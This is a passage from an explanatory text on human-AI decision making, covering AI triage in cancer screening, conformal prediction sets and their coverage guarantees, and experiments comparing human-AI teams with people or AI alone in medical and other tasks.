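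The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the rise therefore comes from the extra cancers found. Many of these were probably dangerous cancers caught early, but some might never have caused harm. Twenty-three of the 76 were *in situ* cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue.

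The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the cases. Sending most mammograms to one reader explains the saving in work, but radiologists may have found more cancers because of the highlighting, because they paid more attention to cases rated as high-risk, or both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also reviews two other prospective trials. In one, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the number of cancers found was about the same as with standard reading. In the other, in Korea, single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review advises against combining the three results because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

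Results from routine screening are similar to MASAI's, though other explanations are harder to rule out without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was almost the same.

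Sending every mammogram to one reader instead of two can save at most half of the reading, so larger savings require the AI to decide some cases alone. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. It estimated that sending radiologists only the examinations an AI rated as high-risk could have saved about 70% of the reading but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Across the studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that let an AI clear very low-risk mammograms, the AI reduced radiologists' workload by 20% to 70%.

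*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that an AI could sort an average of 42% of chest X-rays without a radiologist, and 55% in a real-world sample of over half a million. Individual studies ranged from 15% to almost 100%, mainly because some samples contained many more sick patients than others. A hospital therefore has to measure the AI's answer rate and error rate on its own patients rather than take either from a published study.

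## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

An AI that is too unsure to give one answer can, instead of abstaining, narrow the possibilities to a *prediction set*, a list of candidate answers. A plant-identification app might respond to a photo with "cow parsley or hemlock", which helps someone who can tell the two apart and warns someone who was about to eat the plant.

*Coverage* is the probability that a prediction set contains the right answer. Any AI could reach 100% by including every possible answer, so the aim is to reach a chosen level with small sets. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, guarantees the chosen level no matter how bad the AI is. It needs a sample of graded cases, which an audit can provide.

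### Building a set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*. It works like this:

1. Choose α, the highest acceptable probability that a set misses the right answer, and collect n graded cases that nobody used to train the AI.
2. Give each graded case a score that is higher the worse the AI did. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the right answer.
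3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer as if it were the right one, and list all the answers that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the plant app has 99 graded photos and α is 10%. The rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the app lists every species to which the AI gives a probability of at least 15%:

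| AI's probabilities for a new photo | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| Cow parsley 97%, all others below 2% | Cow parsley |
| Cow parsley 60%, hemlock 30%, wild carrot 10% | Cow parsley, hemlock |
| Hemlock 12%, all others lower | Empty |

The app can add its best guess to an empty set, which can only raise coverage. With fewer than nine graded photos, the rank is higher than n, so the app has to list every species.

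The method also works for numerical estimates, where the score can be the size of the AI's error. If the 90th smallest error in 99 house-price estimates is $40,000, the prediction set for the next house is the AI's estimate plus or minus $40,000.

For yes-or-no questions, a prediction set adds little to abstention, because answering "yes or no" is just another way of abstaining. The AI in the running example is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so its single answers already have 90% coverage. It could raise coverage by answering "yes or no" in the 300 cases where it is less confident. The sets would then contain the right answer in 986 cases, made up of those 300 and 686 of the other 700.

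### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that the graded cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cases drawn at random from the same source meet this condition, but it may fail if the graded cases are photos from spring and the new case is a photo from autumn.

Suppose the score of the right species in the new photo is also known, making 100 scores in total. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the right species whenever the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens when its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower. Coverage is therefore 90%.

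For other values of n and α, rounding up the rank can raise coverage above 1 − α, but by at most 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. With 99 graded cases and α at 10%, the general bounds on coverage are 90% and 91%.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) explains that tied scores can push coverage above the upper limit but not below the lower one. Ties are common with language models, which tend to reuse the same few confidence values, so prediction sets built from those values may be larger than necessary.

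The proof does not depend on how good the AI is. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even if the AI fits the data extremely poorly, but the sets will then be large. If the scores were random noise, each set would contain about 90% of all possible answers, chosen at random. The guarantee does not limit the size of the sets, so whether they are small enough to be useful depends on the AI and the choice of score.

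### An average over cases

The 90% is an average in two ways. First, it averages over the possible samples of graded cases. Once someone has drawn a sample and set the threshold, the coverage over all future cases is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. With 99 graded cases, this number has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across samples and a 6% chance of being below 85%. With 1,000, it is typically between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a sample of about that size. Someone with only 99 cases who wants to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage can use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, but the lists will be longer.

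Second, the guarantee averages over new cases. Suppose 80% of the photos show common species and 20% show rare ones. If the sets contain the right answer for 97% of the common species and 62% of the rare ones, overall coverage is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but someone with a photo of a rare plant would be badly wrong to assume a 90% chance that its name is on the list. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%.

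*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) warns against applying the coverage guarantee to an individual patient. The clearest counterexample is an empty prediction set, which cannot contain the right answer.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual case, but no method can guarantee this without further assumptions and still give useful sets. Suppose a photo's exact details are practically unique, and a method leaves hemlock off its list for that photo more than 10% of the time. Every photo exactly like this one might show hemlock, in which case the method's coverage for them would be below 90%. The graded sample would almost certainly contain no such photos, so the method would build the same lists whether or not they all show hemlock. To guarantee 90% coverage, it would therefore have to list hemlock for this photo at least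 90% of the time, and do the same for every other species, however little the photo looks like it.

The assumption that similar photos tend to show similar plants makes prediction possible. A good AI uses this assumption and may come close to equal coverage across cases, but the conformal guarantee doesn't ensure this.

The choice of score also affects how evenly coverage is spread across cases. Listing every answer above a fixed probability gives short lists on average, but coverage tends to be too low for hard cases and too high for easy ones. *Adaptive prediction sets* reduce this problem by adding answers from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, again set using the graded cases.

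### Groups and rare answers

Guaranteeing coverage for a few large groups is more realistic than guaranteeing it for every case. If each photo's country is recorded, the app can run the procedure separately for each country and guarantee 90% coverage in each. Each group then needs its own graded cases, and the reference-class problem remains, because the guarantee is still an average over all the cases in the group.

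A *class-wise* version guarantees 90% coverage for each species, so the list includes hemlock for at least 90% of photos that show hemlock. The app sets a separate threshold for each species, using graded photos of that species. Since the species in a new photo is unknown, the app checks every species and lists those whose scores are no higher than their own thresholds.

The class-wise version breaks down when some answers are rare. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, tested several methods on photos of 1,081 plant species, many of which had only a handful of photos:

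| Method, with 90% overall coverage as the goal | Average number of species listed | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.57 | 421 |
| Class-wise | 780 | 0 |
| Adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

The standard sets were short but missed 421 species more than half the time. The class-wise sets were useless because a species with fewer than nine graded photos has to be on every list. The compromise in the last row divides the AI's probability for each species by how common that species is, so a rare plant needs a lower probability to get onto the list. It added one species to the average list and more than halved the number of badly covered species. Ding and colleagues also gave extra weight to endangered species, which improved coverage of those species and made the lists only slightly longer.

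The right compromise depends on who reads the list. Ding and colleagues simulated a user who recognises the right species whenever it is listed and another who picks from the list at random. The first user needs only coverage, but a list of 780 names is useless to the second. Real users are probably somewhere in between, and even an expert wouldn't want to read 780 names.

Equal coverage doesn't guarantee equally good decisions either. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that giving people prediction sets can widen the differences in their accuracy between groups. Sets with equal coverage for each group made this worse. Groups on which the AI performs worse need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and people find larger sets harder to use.

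### Keeping coverage when the cases change

If the distribution of cases changes after calibration, exchangeability fails and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. In the earlier example, coverage was 97% for common species and 62% for rare ones. If rare species come to make up half of the photos, overall coverage falls from 90% to 79.5%.

Prediction sets with 90% coverage in each group keep that coverage when only the mix of groups changes. If all groups share a single threshold, someone who knows how the mix has changed can correct the threshold by giving more weight to graded cases from groups that have become more common. As with error rates, both approaches fail if something changes within the groups.

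*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives an upper bound on the coverage lost to such changes. For each graded case, it considers swapping that case with the new one and measures the difference this makes to the data's probabilities, from zero (no change) to at most one. The loss of coverage is no larger than the weighted sum of these differences over all the graded cases. If every difference is 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes one of at least 85%.

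If the cases change gradually, giving recent ones more weight helps, although the threshold then depends on fewer cases and is less stable. The differences are usually unknown, so the result is more useful for designing a method than for calculating a guaranteed figure.

Another approach is to adjust the threshold after every case. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, use a rule of this kind:

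new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and η controls the size of the steps. With α = 10% and η = 0.1, each miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and makes the next list longer, while each success lowers it by 0.01. If the threshold starts at zero and never goes below it, and all scores are between 0 and 1, the share of misses after T cases is at most

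α + (1 + η) / (ηT)

After 1,000 cases, this is 11.1%. The result holds for any cases, even ones from someone trying to defeat the system.

However, somebody has to find out the right answer after every case, which is easy for weather forecasts but not for most medical diagnoses. A useless system could also meet the guarantee. If it listed every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, it would miss exactly 10% of the time.

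### Which action a set justifies

Someone with a list of possible answers still has to decide what to do. Suppose an AI's prediction set for a patient is "viral or bacterial infection", and the doctor values the possible results like this:

| Treatment | If viral | If bacterial |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 2 |
| Antibiotics | 7 | 9 |

A cautious doctor might compare the worst result of each option. Rest could score as low as 2, but antibiotics would score at least 7, so the doctor prescribes antibiotics. If the set had contained only "viral", the doctor would have recommended rest.

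Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that a certain kind of risk-averse person who knows only the set and its coverage should choose the action with the best worst case among the listed answers. This person wants the highest payoff that they can count on with a stated probability, say 90%. A doctor who follows this rule for every patient gets at least the worst-case value for at least 90% of them, on average over patients.

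Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for this goal, a doctor who sees only a set of possible diagnoses can do as well as one who sees full probabilities, if the set is designed for the decision. Such a set contains the diagnoses for which the chosen treatment works well enough, and these are not always the most likely ones. The AI's developer therefore has to know the doctor's options and how the doctor values the results.

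Someone who is risk-averse in this way ignores how bad the remaining 10% of results are. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a third illness that kills without immediate surgery. A set that lists only diagnoses with a probability of at least 15% leaves it out, so a doctor who picks the treatment with the best worst case among the listed diagnoses never considers it. Someone who fears a rare disaster should ask for much higher coverage, or weigh the probability and harm of the disaster against the downsides of preventing it.

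Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a person who wants the highest expected value needs probabilities. A prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so no single rule for turning it into an action is best. In the doctor's table, rest has the higher expected value if the chance of a viral infection is above 70%. The same set could be given when that chance is 80%, where the expected value is 8.4 for rest and 7.4 for antibiotics, or when it is 50%, where it is 6 for rest and 8 for antibiotics.

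Kiyani and colleagues agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who maximise expected value. If an AI's probabilities are calibrated, no other rule based on those probabilities alone has a higher expected value than acting as if they were exactly right. This guarantee also holds only on average across cases, so switching from sets to probabilities doesn't solve the problem of rare plants or unusual patients.

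Most of the decisions discussed so far, such as whether to override or check an AI, depend on expected value. For these decisions, a person should ask for the probabilities as well as the list, or at least for a list ranked by probability.

### Experiments with people

In theory, a prediction set could help people by ruling out most wrong answers and by showing through its size how unsure the AI is. The first proposals relied on simulations. In 2023, for example, Straitouri and colleagues suggested requiring people to choose from the AI's set, and tested the idea on simulated experts.

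*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 450 people. Each did one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence as, for example, a person or a place. Each participant got either no help, a list that always had three answers, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as the three-answer list.

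| Task | AI's first choice was right | Coverage of the conformal sets | Average number of answers in a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, participants with conformal sets were more accurate than those with three-answer lists and those without help. They gained most when the set contained a single answer. They chose an answer from the set about as often as they should have, given its stated coverage. The sets didn't consistently make them faster.

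But participants used the sets far less well than they could have, a practical example of Hullman and colleagues' objection. In the emotion task, someone who always picked the right answer when it was on the list would have scored 91.8%, and someone who always took the AI's first choice would have scored 67.2%. Participants with conformal sets scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for those with three-answer lists. The AI alone also beat participants with sets in the name task, though not in the object task. The researchers deliberately hid the AI's ranking of the answers, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

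The benefit of prediction sets also depends on the kind of case. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the utility of conformal prediction sets for ai-advised image labeling*, compared sets with displays of the AI's single best answer or a fixed number of top answers. On easy images, sets led to the same or lower accuracy. On images unlike those the AI had learned from, sets helped more than the other displays, especially when the sets were short. These images break exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee can't explain why the sets helped. The listed alternatives may have been useful in themselves.

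In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez ran a large study with human participants to test whether people should be allowed to choose an answer outside the prediction set. Participants did better when they had to choose from the set than when they were free to ignore it, and better with smaller sets than with larger ones.

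A compulsory list helps on average but can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a person is right in 800 of 1,000 cases without help, and the sets leave out the right answer in 100 cases. If the person would have got 80 of those 100 right, the list costs them 80 right answers. In the other 900 cases, they would have got 720 right without help. They have to get more than 800 of these right with the list, or 89%, to come out ahead. If they get 95% right, their total rises to 855, even though the list made them wrong in 80 cases that they would have got right alone. (The real cost may be smaller, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.)

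Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a method that lets a designer limit how often this kind of harm occurs. Using human answers from two earlier studies, they found that stricter limits on harm can reduce accuracy. If all errors are equally bad, the more accurate system is better. A hospital might still choose the stricter limit if it would be held responsible for every patient whose doctor made an error but would have been right without the system.

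### Several experts and repeated exchanges

When several experts are available, a prediction set can help decide whose answers to count. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025), an algorithm drops every expert whose first answer isn't in the AI's set. It then uses each expert's past mistakes to estimate which answer in the set is most likely to be right, and keeps the experts whose answers best support that answer. The final answer usually comes from a majority vote among the remaining experts.

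In simulations with recorded human answers to image questions, this method did better than choosing experts at random. It may do less well in practice, because it assumes that the experts' errors are independent and that someone has a good record of their past mistakes. It also excludes an expert who is right when the AI's set omits the correct answer. Because every expert has to give a first answer, the method is more useful for combining opinions than for saving experts' time.

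In conversations with an AI, people change their minds in response to the AI's earlier lists, so the cases are no longer exchangeable with a fixed graded sample. Noorani and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold after every case. They set separate limits on two errors: leaving out a right answer the person already had in mind, and failing to supply the right answer when the person had missed it.

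An experiment tested this with 50 people, who did 20 tasks each. In each task, a participant saw a cluttered image for one second, guessed the number of shapes as a range of three consecutive numbers, and then saw the AI's list. After another brief look at the image, the participant could revise the range, see a new list and give a final range.

Whether the AI's list included the right number made a large difference to participants' revised ranges. With one version of the system, participants who had the right number in their initial range dropped it 35.3% of the time if the AI's list omitted it and 5.1% of the time if the list included it. With another version, participants who had initially missed the right number added it 35.8% of the time if the AI listed it and 6.4% of the time if it didn't.

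These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of the lists, since the AI probably omitted the right number more often for confusing images, where people were more likely to change their minds anyway. Comparing the versions of the system is fairer, because participants received one at random. Participants whose AI was allowed to omit their right answers more often also abandoned those answers more often, so the lists probably caused at least part of the effect.

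The study also shows that people treat an answer's omission from the list as evidence against it, which is reasonable if the list has high coverage. But coverage was an average here too, and participants could not tell when a particular omission was a mistake.

### Filtering the claims in a text

A language model's answer to an open question can contain many claims, and listing every possible answer would be hopeless. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the conformal method to this problem by deleting doubtful claims until the rest are probably all true. It works like this for 99 graded answers and a 90% guarantee:

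1. Split each answer into separate claims and give every claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it appears when the model answers the same question again.
2. Have someone mark the claims as right or wrong. For each answer, write down the highest confidence among its wrong claims, or zero if it has none.
3. Take the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as the threshold.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim whose confidence is no higher than the threshold.

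The proof is the same as before. The highest confidence among the new answer's wrong claims has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, and if it is, the filter deletes all of those claims.

In tests on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee that 80% to 90% of answers contained no wrong claims while keeping most of the original text. The filter can still delete a lot, because a single wrong claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. Suppose an answer has ten claims with independent errors. Six have high confidence and are each right 99.5% of the time, and four have lower confidence and are each right 88% of the time. The answer is free of errors only 58% of the time. Deleting the four lower-confidence claims raises this to 97%, but it removes 40% of the claims, and about seven of every eight deleted claims are true.

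Better confidence scores would reduce this waste by letting the filter delete fewer true claims for each false one it removes. In 2024, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès proposed lowering the guarantee for answers that would otherwise lose too much text, and telling the reader the lower figure. They also pointed out that the original guarantee is an average over topics, so a filter could be too strict for biographies of famous people and too lenient for those of obscure ones.

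A filter can meet its guarantee by deleting every claim, because an empty answer counts as free of errors, just as a selective system can avoid errors by never answering. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions. If the filter deletes a true warning about a drug's side effects, the advice may be dangerous even if every remaining sentence is correct.

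## Human–AI teams compared with the AI alone

When people used prediction sets to label emotions and names, they did worse than the AI's first choice alone. AI advice usually makes people more accurate, but many would have been more accurate still if they had copied every answer the AI gave.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

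The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples:

| Human–AI team compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
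| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with an AI does better than about 74% of people without one. The true gain may be smaller, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs when comparing human–AI teams with the better of the human alone or the AI alone.

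Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, made up about 85% of the comparisons. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over, while in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

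Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. One research group used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

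That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. Suppose a person switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the disagreements in which it is right and 20% of those in which it is wrong. In the running example, they gain 96 right answers and lose 12, so their score rises from 800 to 884, 16 short of the AI's. If the two accuracies are swapped, the person gets 900 right alone and the AI gets 800. With the same switching rates, the person gains 36 right answers and loses 32, and ends up with 904. They are no better at telling good advice from bad than before, but they now start with the higher score.

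On average, neither the type of participant nor showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made a significant difference. Explanations could still have helped in some tasks and done harm in others. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team.

Most of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a hospital might want a doctor to review an AI's decisions even if this lowers average accuracy, as long as the doctor catches rare but disastrous errors.

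### Results since 2023

Teams seemed for a while to be catching up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall difference between teams and the better of the human or the AI alone.

Later results don't support this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor to the 2024 review, covers 1,955 comparisons between people with an AI and people without one. The average gain from having an AI is 0.53, close to the earlier figure. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the shortfall may not have grown. An increase would not be surprising, though, since AIs now outperform the people they advise at more and more tasks.

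Fewer than one in ten of these comparisons included the AI alone, so most of the evidence that AI helps people can't show whether the person added anything. For example, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those who used a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. The model clearly helped, but these figures don't show whether the students would have done even better by copying its answers.

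### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

Knowing that a team did worse than its AI doesn't explain why. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) makes this point about all comparisons of average scores. The framework by Guo and colleagues goes further by comparing the team's actual score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the score of the better party alone.
- The *rational benchmark* is the expected score of someone who sees each case and both answers, knows how these relate to the truth, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
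- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best expected score for someone who must take the AI's answer in disagreements exactly as often as the real person did.

*Reliance loss* is what the person lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, measured as the gap between the rational and the mis-reliant benchmark. *Discrimination loss* is what they lost by following it in the wrong cases, measured as the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and their actual score.

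Suppose the person in the running example can see whether the AI is highly confident or less confident. Their rational benchmark is the 911 right answers from earlier, which they reach by overriding the AI in the 99 disagreements where it is less confident and following it in the other 121, a reliance level of 55%. A person who sides with the AI in a random half of the disagreements has nearly the same reliance level, 50%, but gets only 850 cases right.

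To split this loss of 61, imagine someone who must also override the AI 110 times but chooses the cases as well as possible. They use 99 overrides on the less confident answers and have to spend the other 11 on highly confident ones. The person is right in only 5 of those 121 disagreements, so the extra overrides lose about ten right answers:

| Policy | Reliance level | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
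| Best policy (rational benchmark) | 55% | 911 |
| Best policy with 110 overrides (mis-reliant benchmark) | 50% | 901 |
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 100% | 900 |
| Follow the AI in a random half | 50% | 850 |

The reliance loss is 10 right answers (1.0 percentage point of accuracy), and the discrimination loss is 51 (5.1 points). By contrast, a person who always follows the AI has a reliance level 45 points too high but loses only 11 right answers. So a reliance level close to the ideal is weak evidence that someone is using an AI well.

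### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied this method to published experiments. In one, from 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with different amounts of help from an AI. They concluded that people did better, and accepted more of the AI's answers, when it gave them more information.

In the reanalysis, the AI alone outscored the participants in every condition. Even if the participants had chosen perfectly when to follow the AI, they would have scored below it at the rate they followed it, so they must have followed it too rarely. The rational benchmark was also barely higher than the AI's own score, which means the participants' own information could add almost nothing useful to the AI's advice. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing complementarity, whatever help the participants received.

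Participants who were told the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than those who saw which words had influenced its answer, but their reliance loss was similar. This is a little surprising, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong.

The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Here the teams did achieve complementarity, with or without explanations, but they gained only a small part of what a rational decision-maker could have. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed it more often than was ideal, but find that nearly all of the loss came from accepting its answers in the wrong cases. Advising these participants to be more sceptical in general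 would hardly have helped, because they needed a way to tell which answers to doubt.

The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. Guo and colleagues calculated it using their upper estimate of what a rational person could have inferred, so some errors they counted as poor choices may have been unavoidable. They report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Deciding first seems to have helped them follow the AI about as often as they should, but not to recognise when they should follow it.

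### Doctors with an AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports what is still one of the best-known examples of a human–AI team doing worse than the AI alone. In late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4, now long outdated, as well as their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

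The trial is weaker evidence than it first appears. The 92% comes from only three runs with a prompt the researchers had carefully refined, whereas the doctors wrote their own. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of GPT-4 runs from −4 to 8 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The review also notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

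A much larger experiment does provide evidence about the cause. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with or without an AI's estimates, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

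The AI had an AUROC (the chance that it rates a random patient with a condition as more likely to have it than a random patient without it) of 0.85, which was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best combination of a radiologist's and the AI's estimates would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, on average.

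The AI's help moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The help also made them more accurate when they were unsure themselves and less accurate when they were already confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight only reduces the benefit of its advice, but treating the estimates as independent can make the advice harmful, as it did for the loan officer who counted the credit report twice. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most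 cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimates.

Heart specialists also made limited use of an AI in a trial by Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed severe stenosis, once with the AI and once without it:

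| | Severe cases found | False alarms among the other 100 | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 79.4% | about 6 | about 86.5% |
| Cardiologists with the AI | 83.8% | about 7 | about 88.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 18 | 91% |

The approximate figures follow from the paper's other results. The improvement in the cardiologists' accuracy could be due to chance, but they read the scans 24% faster with the AI.

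Following the AI every time would have found about 16 more severe cases than the cardiologists found with its help, but it would also have raised about 11 more false alarms. That would be worthwhile if missing a severe case is worse than making an unnecessary referral. The 18 false alarms all involved patients with moderate stenosis and signs of heart damage, some of whom might have benefited from a referral anyway.

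However, the perfect detection rate probably overstates the AI's ability, because the AI applies clinical guidelines with much the same cut-offs that the researchers used to define severe stenosis. In an earlier test on other US patients, it found only 82.2% of severe cases. The AI's maker also sponsored the trial, and several of the researchers work for the company or have received fees from it.

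### Members of the public with a chatbot

In these trials, the AI usually had the relevant information before it gave advice, but people who consult a chatbot have to supply that information themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two descriptions of medical problems and, for each, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

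The models did well when the researchers gave them the full description, but much of this ability was lost in conversation:

| | How often a relevant condition was named |
|---|---|
| Models with the full description | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | about 69% |
| Participants' final answers | less than 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because participants left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and participants added more later in only seven of those. The models also misread some messages. Two people described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

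The second drop happened because participants often didn't use the right suggestion when they got it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were relevant. Participants listed 1.3 on average, 38.7% of which were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

Participants with a chatbot were worse than those without one at naming a relevant condition, and about equally good at choosing a course of action. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so their advice on what to do was less valuable than their advice on conditions.

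"AI alone" means something different here than in the X-ray experiment. A hospital can send an X-ray straight to an AI, but a patient at home has no doctor to write a complete description of their symptoms. A user might reach the 94.9% by giving the model every relevant detail and repeating its answer. Newer models may do better in conversation, especially if they ask more questions, but their scores on medical exams won't show whether they do. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so testing only with them would have made the chatbots look much more useful than they were.

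### Trivia teams that beat their AIs

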